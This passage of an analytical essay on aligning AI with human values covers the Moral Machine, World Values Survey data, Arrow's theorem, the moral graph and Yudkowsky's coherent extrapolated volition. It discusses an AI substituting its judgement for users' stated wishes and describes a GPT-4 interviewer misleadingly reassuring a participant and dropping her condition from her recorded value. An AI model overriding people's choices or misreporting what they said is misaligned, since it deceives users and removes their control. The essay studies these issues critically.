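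Even if Claude always acts on what users would endorse on reflection, Anthropic has decided what counts as reflection and Claude has guessed the result. A user who disagrees may be told that he doesn't know what he really wants. Sharma and colleagues themselves warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions. Tan and colleagues fear a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful AI tried to optimise everyone's preferences together, and they want the people affected to negotiate the standards that AI systems follow. A company that sells access to a chatbot also has a financial reason to conclude that its users would endorse relying on it.

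The objection is a good one, but it also applies to approval ratings. A company that trains on thumbs-up clicks has decided, without telling users, that their first reactions should count for more than their opinions a month later. Writing the rule down at least lets people argue with it. Developers also make other such choices without writing them down. When Ellis and Huang gave an AI a person's past choices and written instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference. Users of either model would have had no easy way to know which source it would follow.

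A chatbot can guess less by asking users what they want. It could ask at the start whether someone wants to learn to write difficult messages or just wants them written, and ask again after a few months, much as some people in the phone experiment set limits on their future use. Sharma and colleagues suggest periodic check-ins like this. The company would still choose when to ask and how to word the question, and months of conversation with the chatbot might have influenced the answer. But the user could say no, which she can't do if the chatbot only predicts her answer.

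## The Moral Machine and the moral graph: asking many people what they value

A chatbot can treat each user differently, but some machines need a single rule for everyone they affect. A self-driving car with failed brakes cannot act on both its passenger's values and those of the pedestrian in front of it. Whoever writes the rule can start by asking many people what they value, and researchers have tried this in two different ways. The Moral Machine collected millions of responses to pictures of crashes, while the moral graph draws on a chatbot's interviews with 500 Americans.

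### Forty million choices about crashes

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe a website they opened in June 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone and asked what the car should do. In one example, the car can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. Each session had 13 such dilemmas, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each. The site went viral, and the researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

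The dilemmas varied nine things, including how many people were in each group, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Because the software mixed these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered with the rest averaged out. Their measure for age was

probability of sparing the young − probability of sparing the old = 0.49.

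When one group is young and the other old, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young in about three-quarters of the choices. Visitors also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about themselves, and the preferences pointed the same way in every group the researchers compared. For example, men also favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

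The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and used a statistical method to sort them into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Eastern respondents had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Southern respondents cared more than others about sparing women and fit people, and less about sparing humans over pets.

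Countries differed mainly in how strongly they held a preference, and seldom in which group they would save. The clusters are closer together than they sound, because the researchers formed them by rescaling each preference to show how far a country lay from the average country, which can make small differences look large. On the original scale, most countries' figures for sparing the young lay between roughly 0.4 and 0.6, meaning that the young survived in roughly 70% to 80% of choices.

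The visitors had chosen to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not represent their countries. But the answers followed known differences between societies. Countries that were culturally closer to the United States tended to give more similar answers, and people in more unequal countries favored high-status characters more strongly.

### When equal treatment is an option

The dilemmas offered only two outcomes, so participants could not answer that age or sex should make no difference. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had taken that position in 2017, when it ruled out distinctions based on personal features. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the public agreed. They asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain which groups a car should kill and which it should save. Some participants had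 to pick a group, while others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but not that anybody wanted racist cars on the road.

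In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the Moral Machine team pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. A car that treats everyone equally could also be described as one that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people, and fewer participants might have chosen it under that description. Bigman and Gray had run a second study with more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%) and status (84.7%). But support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, and 53.1% of people now preferred to spare those who were obeying the law.

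The team also had unpublished data from the website. After their 13 choices, visitors could set a slider for how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. Among 585,531 people who used the sliders, the most common setting for sex and fitness was equal treatment. For age it was not, and most people still favoured the young. Social status was the only feature on which the sliders clearly contradicted the earlier choices. People had tended to save high-status characters, but on the sliders they wanted the car to ignore status.

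The status result is good evidence that some of the clicks recorded momentary preferences that people would disown. The evidence on age is harder to interpret. About 80% of the people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, and the slider users did not. But the slider users had just made 13 choices that did not allow equal treatment, and the software had used those choices to set each slider's starting position. Neither group heard any arguments or had a night to think it over. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may hold fragments of inconsistent preferences that have not yet solidified. If so, a better questionnaire would not reveal people's answer, because they have not formed one yet.

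### How far apart people are

Choices about imaginary crashes may reveal little about how people want to live. Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked representative samples in many countries about subjects such as religion, divorce and raising children. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed responses from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and measured how much the averages differed between countries in each of the survey's seven waves.

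The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. It grew most for questions about tolerating individual choices, rising by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% for whether euthanasia is. In each country's first wave of the survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent wave, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

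This counts against the old prediction that trade, wealth and Western films would gradually give everyone the same values. But Jackson and Medvedev estimate that the average change across all 40 questions was small, a rise of about 0.024 over the whole period on the scale from 0 to 1. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, the gap grew mainly in the first five waves and then levelled off. Much of it opened because other continents grew more permissive while average views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Neighbouring countries became more alike. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, found that rules about ordinary behaviour had relaxed but still differed between cultures.

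National averages also hide disagreement within countries. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and ideological polarization on a global scale*, found that rich countries are more divided over abortion and divorce than poor ones, where most people hold conservative views. An AI company that adjusted its product to each country's average would still give many people in rich countries answers they reject. None of this shows whether people would disagree even after thinking it all through, because living through forty years of history is different from reflecting carefully.

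### Disagreement about facts and about values

Agreement can be as misleading as an average. In an earlier survey, 1,500 people from 75 countries each wrote a few sentences about how AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

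Most of those people asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted the AI to lay out every side and let them decide, others wanted it to follow expert consensus or rely on peer-reviewed science, and a few wanted truths that are unpopular or politically incorrect. No single answer about a fringe medical theory would satisfy all of them. Because most respondents never explained what they meant by truth, the study does not show how many people hold each view. Respondents also wrote whatever came to mind, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately on which values those answers expressed.

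Other disagreements were explicit. Of the people who mentioned limits on what an AI will say, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this dispute ultimately moral rather than empirical. That seems too simple, because one critic of limits gave the empirical reason that a frank book about suicide had reduced their own suicidal thoughts. Researchers could study whether such information helps or harms most people who look for it. But someone might hold that adults are entitled to the information even if it does harm, and no study of its effects could refute that.

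One way to tell whether people disagree about facts or values is to ask what they would think if their opponents were right about the facts. A supporter of limits who would drop them if they protected nobody disagrees with the critics about the facts, while one who would keep them anyway disagrees about values. The Moral Machine removed factual disagreement by stating with certainty who would die in each case. In ordinary life, people disagree about facts and values at once, and sometimes about who can settle the facts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a user who asked a chatbot whether COVID vaccines were safe and took its accurate answers for propaganda, so more evidence from the chatbot would not have persuaded that user.

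### A majority against every future

People who agree on every fact can still want different futures, and then someone has to combine their wishes. Suppose three equally large groups must choose among three futures. In future A, people stay much as they are and machines do the dull work. In B, people freely redesign their own minds. In C, humanity spends most of its wealth on ending animal suffering.

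| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever future they get, two-thirds of the people would have preferred the same alternative.

The order of voting then decides the result. If people vote on A against B first and then put the winner against C, they get C. If they start with B against C, they get A, and if they start with C against A, they get B. An AI that arranged the votes could produce any of the three futures while obeying the majority each time. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help here, because all three futures tie.

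Every person in this example has a clear and consistent ranking, perhaps reached after years of thought, but the population as a whole has no settled preference. Settling each person's values is therefore not enough to settle a society's.

Such cycles need not be common. They require at least three options. They do not arise when everyone places the options on the same scale, such as from lower to higher taxes, and likes each option less the further it is from their favourite. If a very large number of people ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear about 9% of the time.

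The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any method that turns the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into a single ranking for the group. The group's ranking has to be consistent, so if it places A above B and B above C, it must place A above C. In the theorem's standard form, no such method can meet all four of these conditions:

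1. The method works whatever rankings people have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
3. The group's order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Majority voting between pairs meets all four conditions, but it does not always produce a consistent ranking, as the three futures show. Scoring by points always does, but it breaks the third condition. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two people then change their ranking to B, A, C, A beats B by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

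Under Arrow's theorem, any method will fail on some sets of rankings, though not necessarily on all of them, so its designer has to choose which condition to give up. The theorem applies only to methods that use nothing but rankings, and the economist Amartya Sen concluded that social choice needs more information. One candidate is how strongly each person feels, but using it requires a way to compare strength of feeling between people. The moral graph instead uses people's views on how values fit together.

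### From slogans to values cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value as something a person looks for when choosing, and not merely as a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it feels intimate enough for a good conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it concerns what the person cares about in the friendship. This definition is closer to Watson's idea of valuing than to Frankfurt's second-order desires, since it concerns what someone sees as part of living well.

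Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT: what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how a parent can make a ten-year-old do his homework, or which weapons the rioters used at the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its response, and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asked follow-up questions. If the participant gave a rule or slogan, the chatbot might ask what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by it, or about somebody they admired. The questions were meant to reveal what the person had paid attention to. Someone who began with "talk to a religious leader" might turn out to care that the girl has older, wiser people in her life.

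The chatbot then wrote a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for instance, lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest and chances to guide them towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The software merged cards that seemed to express the same value, leaving 85.

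### How the graph picks a winner

Participants next judged whether moving from one value to another made a person wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the old one, because the new value either captures what really mattered about the old one or balances the old one with other things that matter. GPT-4 wrote a short story about each move. In one, a parent who used to focus on inspiring discipline comes to see that curiosity is a stronger source of achievement. Each participant read three stories and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the character had become wiser.

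If most people agreed that one value was wiser than another, and few thought the reverse, the software drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting moral graph has 100 arrows, each of which applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress.

To find the winning value in a context, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A value scores higher if arrows point to it, and higher still if those arrows come from high-scoring values. Suppose three values each have an arrow to a fourth, S, and S has an arrow to a fifth, T. With PageRank's usual settings, T wins with about 4.0 times the score of each of the first three values, while S has about 3.6 times their score. Counting arrows would instead make S the winner by three to one.

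Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the chain of referrals. They think it ranks values informed by experience more highly. "Informed Autonomy" was the value most often named by participants who had had an abortion or considered one. As more judgements came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. This is only one promising example, and about 13 of those participants had named the value.

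The method assumes that if S is wiser than the first three values and T is wiser than S, then T is wiser than the first three. Majority judgments do not always follow this pattern, as the three futures show. When the researchers found one small cycle in their data, they ignored its arrows. They say their process cannot resolve cycles, and suggest either voting or giving different people different AI models. So the moral graph does not get around Arrow's theorem. It leaves some values unranked, and it relies on cycles being rare when people judge wisdom instead of stating preferences, as they were in this study.

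### What Republicans and Democrats agreed on

*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier account of the same trial, reports that Republicans and Democrats tended to name slightly different values, but in many cases both judged some third value to be wiser than either. For example, they agreed that it is better to help someone who is confused about a choice engage with the confusion than follow their intuition. In that first analysis, the researchers dropped only 2 of 71 possible arrows because people disagreed about the direction.

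About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also showed people where their own value had ended up, beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. According to an appendix to the 2024 paper, 89% endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can think the position is fair and still prefer their own value.

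The parties agreed about how a chatbot should talk to a girl who is considering an abortion, but not about abortion itself. That may be enough agreement for a chatbot, since the girl makes the decision herself. It would not help an AI that had to draft abortion law, because one side would have to lose. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are really about power and have no balancing value to find. They also note that they have not tried the process in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. None of the participants had used an AI trained on the graph, so the Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

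### Thick models of value

In December 2025 a much larger group took up the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They share the worry that an obedient AI can still do harm, and they want to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. As an example of what goes wrong now, they describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection turns into engagement figures for the ranking software, daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market, none of which shows what the person wanted.

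They blame this partly on how companies and researchers record values. Lists of preferences and records of clicks leave out people's reasons. Plain text can be ambiguous. If a student asks an AI instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam, the AI could conclude that it should give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

Their alternative is "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value and specify how values relate to each other, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence without determining what anyone says. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the listener might explain when each should come first. The moral graph is one of their main examples, although they admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical and that few exist. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) have since tested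 a related approach at OpenAI that pairs people's rankings of chatbot answers with explicit criteria explaining those rankings.

The comparison with grammar makes the approach sound more neutral than it is. Edelman and colleagues class "follow Biblical teachings" as a slogan and say an interviewer should look for the value behind it. But some believers care most about obeying God, with no deeper value behind it. Asking them for a deeper reason already means taking a position on their religion.

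### Did the interviewer produce the agreement?

Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview, which shows how this can happen. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several questions, the chatbot summarized her value in a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted the card only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own.

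The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. When she still refused, the chatbot repeated this and asked again. She said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted the value. Its reassurance was misleading, since the Meaning Alignment Institute's stated aim was one model that would work for everybody. The printed card also leaves out her condition, so a real disagreement about religion was recorded as a value that most Americans could accept.

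The later steps could add to the effect. The researchers had GPT-4 write each story to make the move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. Participants also read stories close to their own concerns, so the people who judged a move between two religious values were probably more religious than average. The 500 participants read three stories each, which gives 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 on average for each of the 100 arrows. An arrow may therefore reflect agreement among a dozen or so people with similar interests.

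*Full-Stack Alignment* raises a version of this objection against methods that collect values as plain text. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to separate what a person wanted from what the AI suggested and the person accepted. They think structured values resist this better. But in the moral graph, a language model also conducts the interview, writes the card and tells the story. The interviews about social media feeds had the same weakness, with participants copying out the interviewer's suggestions. In the crash studies, changing a few words moved answers by 16 points or more.

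In the method's defence, people usually get past slogans by answering questions. A good friend or teacher also asks what lies behind a rule, and nobody says the friend invented the answer. Most participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and they may have been right. But how they felt after fifteen minutes can't settle whether it did, because they would be satisfied whether the interviewer had helped them or just persuaded them.

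An experiment could separate people's values from the effects of the interviewer and the storytelling. Researchers would randomly assign people to be interviewed by a trained human or by one of several companies' language models, or to fill in a written form. If people who start with the same opinion end up with different values depending on who interviewed them, the interviewer is influencing their answers. The researchers could also write every story in both directions. Half of the readers would see a parent move from discipline to curiosity, and the other half would see an equally persuasive story about the reverse. If 80% approve of the first move and 20% approve of the second, people are judging the values, whereas 75% approval of both would mean they are judging the storytelling.

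The people judging each move should come from the whole population, including those who would dislike the result. A month later, without the chatbot, they could try to pick their own card from several similar ones, then rate real answers from an AI trained on the winning values. The woman who objected to "Religious Adherence" would need to see such an AI helping a Muslim follow Islam. Researchers could also repeat the process in Australia and Pakistan, where the World Values Survey independently measures how far apart people's values were at the start.

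## Coherent extrapolated volition: an AI that acts on what people would want

The moral graph recorded what people said they valued during a short interview. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed going much further, with a superintelligent AI that would predict what people would want if they knew far more and had far longer to think, and then act on the wishes they would share. He called these wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Such an AI might serve people who have not worked out what they want, because it would do much of the working out for them. That depends on whether there is a fact about what a person would want under better conditions, and whether there is a reason to give that fact more weight than what the person wants now.

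### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but a friend knows that it is in box B. If the friend hands over box A, Fred will get what he asked for and wish he had chosen the other. The friend could instead tell him where the diamond is, give him box B or quietly move the diamond into box A. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for that sense. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he were different in some way, in this case if he knew where the diamond was.

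That step is so small that people hardly notice it. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. His answer might vary greatly with chance events along the way, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of the people he could become. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he would not want an AI to cover the solar system with them.

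Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him, because humans predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. Yudkowsky applies a different rule to something as powerful as a genie. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and the genie shooting him. But the genie's power also makes a wrong guess about Fred's volition more dangerous.

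### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky describes CEV, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Under CEV, the AI should act where these extrapolated wishes converge and support one another. It should also extrapolate people's wishes, and interpret the result, in the way they wish it to.

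Fred needs more knowledge when he chooses between the boxes. Faster thinking, which Yudkowsky extends to include smarter thinking, helps with a different kind of mistake. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, then realise after another week of thought that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.

The phrase "the people we wished we were" brings in second-order desires. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that he actually hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. If Fred knew more, he would stop hoping to become pure energy, but his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified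 at the murder. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. "We may want things we don't want to want", he writes, and we may also want things we wouldn't want to want if we knew more.

In this example, the second-order desire wins because it survives better information and grows with time, not just because it is second-order. This partly answers Watson's objection that a desire about desires has no special authority. In a less comfortable case, a soldier might wish he felt no pity for prisoners. An AI that made him more like the person he wished he were would remove the pity, unless greater knowledge or longer thought changed his wish. Yudkowsky uses "humane" for what we, being human, wish we were. The word suggests that people mostly wish to be kinder, but he says he is not sure that extrapolation would bring out the good in human nature.

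"Grown up farther together" means that the AI has to extrapolate how people would interact as well as how each would develop, because people influence one another, often for the better. The AI might leave out some influences, such as the search for ever more appealing trash television.

The remaining clauses let people's wishes shape the procedure itself. The AI first works out which of Fred's desires he would want it to count, then works out what he wants. The procedure can also rewrite or replace itself if people would want it to.

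### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes three ways in which predictions about what someone would want can be more or less trustworthy, including spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only that someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, someone might refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not.

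Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as someone explained it, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious, as with Fred's wish not to kill Steve. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

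Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can increase spread or reduce it. A person who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect millions of later choices. Extrapolating further lets the AI correct more of the person's mistakes, but it also makes it harder for the person to tell whether the AI has made a mistake.

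### Combining the wishes

The AI also has to combine the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. Yudkowsky calls wishes coherent when many people would strongly and clearly want the same thing and few would strongly oppose it. The weight of a wish depends on how many people share it, how strong and clear it is, and how settled their philosophies are. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

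He gives no formula. As a rough illustration, suppose a side's weight is its percentage of the population multiplied by the strength and clarity of its wish, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the wish of the 60% has a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, their weight is 60 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6. If the wish of the 10% has a strength of 0.9 and a clarity of 1, their weight is 10 × 0.9 × 1 = 9.

Counting strength of feeling avoids Arrow's theorem, but Yudkowsky does not say how to compare one person's feelings with another's. The weighting also favours fanatics, because someone who has never doubted a cause has strong, unmuddled wishes about it, while someone who sees merit on both sides may have weak or muddled ones. Extrapolation should correct ill-founded certainty before the AI adds up people's wishes, but the weighting depends on how well it does so.

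In Yudkowsky's scheme, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Ruling out one narrow set of futures leaves the others open, whereas steering humanity into one narrow set closes off nearly everything else. He imagines an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. This might be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The distinction is harder to draw in other cases; for example, an AI that prevented parents from editing their children's genes would impose inherited diseases on some of those children.

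If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess. It should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely. If the AI finds that humanity does not want anything in this sense, Yudkowsky forbids programmers to force a different answer out of it. More likely, people's wishes will cohere on some matters and not on others. An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong quotes him explaining that the AI should then act only on the coherent parts and keep the other options open.

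Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules within two days, and left both versions in the paper. He had come to see CEV as an "initial dynamic", a procedure that runs first and works out what people would want to replace it with. They might choose another AI, a legislature or a constitution. If every change to the procedure required a compromise, improving on the programmers' first attempt would be very hard. He therefore thought that a strong enough win might need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely. The rules about how much agreement each action needs would mostly be left for people to adopt later if they wanted them. That weakens the protection considerably, because a majority that can rewrite the whole procedure can impose more than it could through any single action.

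### Why not use the programmers' own values?

It would be simpler to give the AI a short list of good principles. Yudkowsky objects that people have hundreds of drives and a list of ten would leave out most of them, so an AI following it might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. A fixed list would also preserve its writers' moral mistakes. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and future generations may be just as horrified by something ordinary today, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that sets out his later thinking, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

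Yudkowsky's argument from fairness uses an example from 2004. Suppose programmers from al-Qaeda are about to build a superintelligence. They are skilled and cautious, and they fear that their own errors will spoil the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. He would ignore them if they told him to implement the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that might still lead him out of what they see as his deepest errors. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and thought faster, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, since they couldn't get him to include only Muslims. The al-Qaeda programmers should then follow the same advice, and so should the American.

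The argument is compelling only to people who think they might be fundamentally wrong. A believer who is certain that scripture settles the matter has no reason to treat his position and an unbeliever's as symmetrical. Yudkowsky includes the doubt in his example by assuming that the terrorists are unusually cautious about morality.

Arbital illustrates CEV with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would be unhappy with an average of the two, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. The comparison makes CEV look better than it should, because both physicists are trying to measure the same thing, and Yudkowsky doubts that every human is asking the same moral question.

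The programmers would still have considerable influence. Yudkowsky accepts that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones. He would include everyone now alive and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add chimpanzees. He rejects giving each person an AI that follows only that person's volition. People could move from a collective procedure to separate ones but not back again, so the programmers would have to get the rules for how individuals interact right the first time. He also worries that six-month-old infants may have no wish, however far extrapolated, to grow into human adults.

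### A judge with an off switch

The starting procedure would contain no bill of rights. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, though he guesses that people's extrapolated wishes would add some rights. If only 20% of people would turn out kind after extrapolation, the other 80% might exclude them from the procedure, or let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He admits this is a real possibility, but thinks that programmers who ruled it out in advance would be taking over the world.

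The programmers may refuse to go ahead, however. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Before the AI acted, a person he calls the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer were no, the programmers could try another plausible way of asking what humanity wants, up to perhaps three in all. Choosing among three gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Trying sixteen would give them four bits and look like gerrymandering.

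The judge would have to tell moral progress from disaster, and people want the AI's help partly because they are unreliable at that. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people today. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage.

### Yudkowsky's later view

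Yudkowsky later decided that CEV was too difficult for the first superhuman AI. According to Arbital, developers should first build a system with a limited task that would get humanity out of immediate danger, and they might agree in advance to try CEV next. Before they could even tell a system to carry out CEV, it would have to be able to learn goals and, building on that, understand what people mean. Arbital also recommends planning for the limited system if general AI is twenty years away or less.

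He also became more relaxed about incoherence. If people agree that they don't want a paperclip-making AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should save them and leave their pizzas alone. The same approach works for one person with inconsistent wishes. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, find out which one the person enjoys most, or point out that the preferences are circular and ask again. At least the helper could make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Leaving the hard choices to people makes CEV look more workable, but some choices can't be left to each person separately. If one group wants to fill a distant galaxy with cities and another wants to leave it untouched, they can't both have their way.

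Arbital also defends minorities with strong preferences. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide everything else, so a small group strongly opposed to hurting them should be able to prevent it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's point that some ways of bargaining would give spiteful people far too much power.

Suppose that representatives of everyone's wishes negotiate, and that if they fail to agree, one person picked at random becomes dictator. Suppose also that 1% of people would really like to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If a heaven is worth 1 to each of the others and they all agree on what it should be like, the expected value of failing to agree is

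0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An ordinary person would do better to accept a future worth nothing, so the 1% could demand all of humanity's resources in exchange for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from that bargaining rule, and that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. He added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing" anyway.

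### No single self for every life

Even for one person, an AI may have no definite answer to predict. Philosophers have studied a similar idea for more than a century, since Henry Sidgwick wrote about what a man would desire if he could accurately foresee the consequences of each choice. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) criticises one form of this idea, that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Rosati calls this fully informed self the Ideal Advisor. Lewis's theory of value is similar, but it requires vivid imagination instead of full information.

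Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. He thinks a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has had many kisses can't learn what another would be like for a person who has had none, so no one can sample every possible first kiss.

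The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, describes two ways Sobel considers for an adviser to live many lives. If the adviser remembers each life while living the next, the earlier lives will affect how the later ones feel. If the adviser forgets each life and recovers all the memories at the end, the remembered lives will seem quite different from how they felt at the time. Someone who had lived happily as a monk and then as a gambler would look back on each life with memories of the other. Sobel also suspects that recovering so many memories might drive the adviser mad. The difficulty may come from the idealisation itself. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, someone who had lived in every town on earth might no longer be able to feel what it is to love just one of them.

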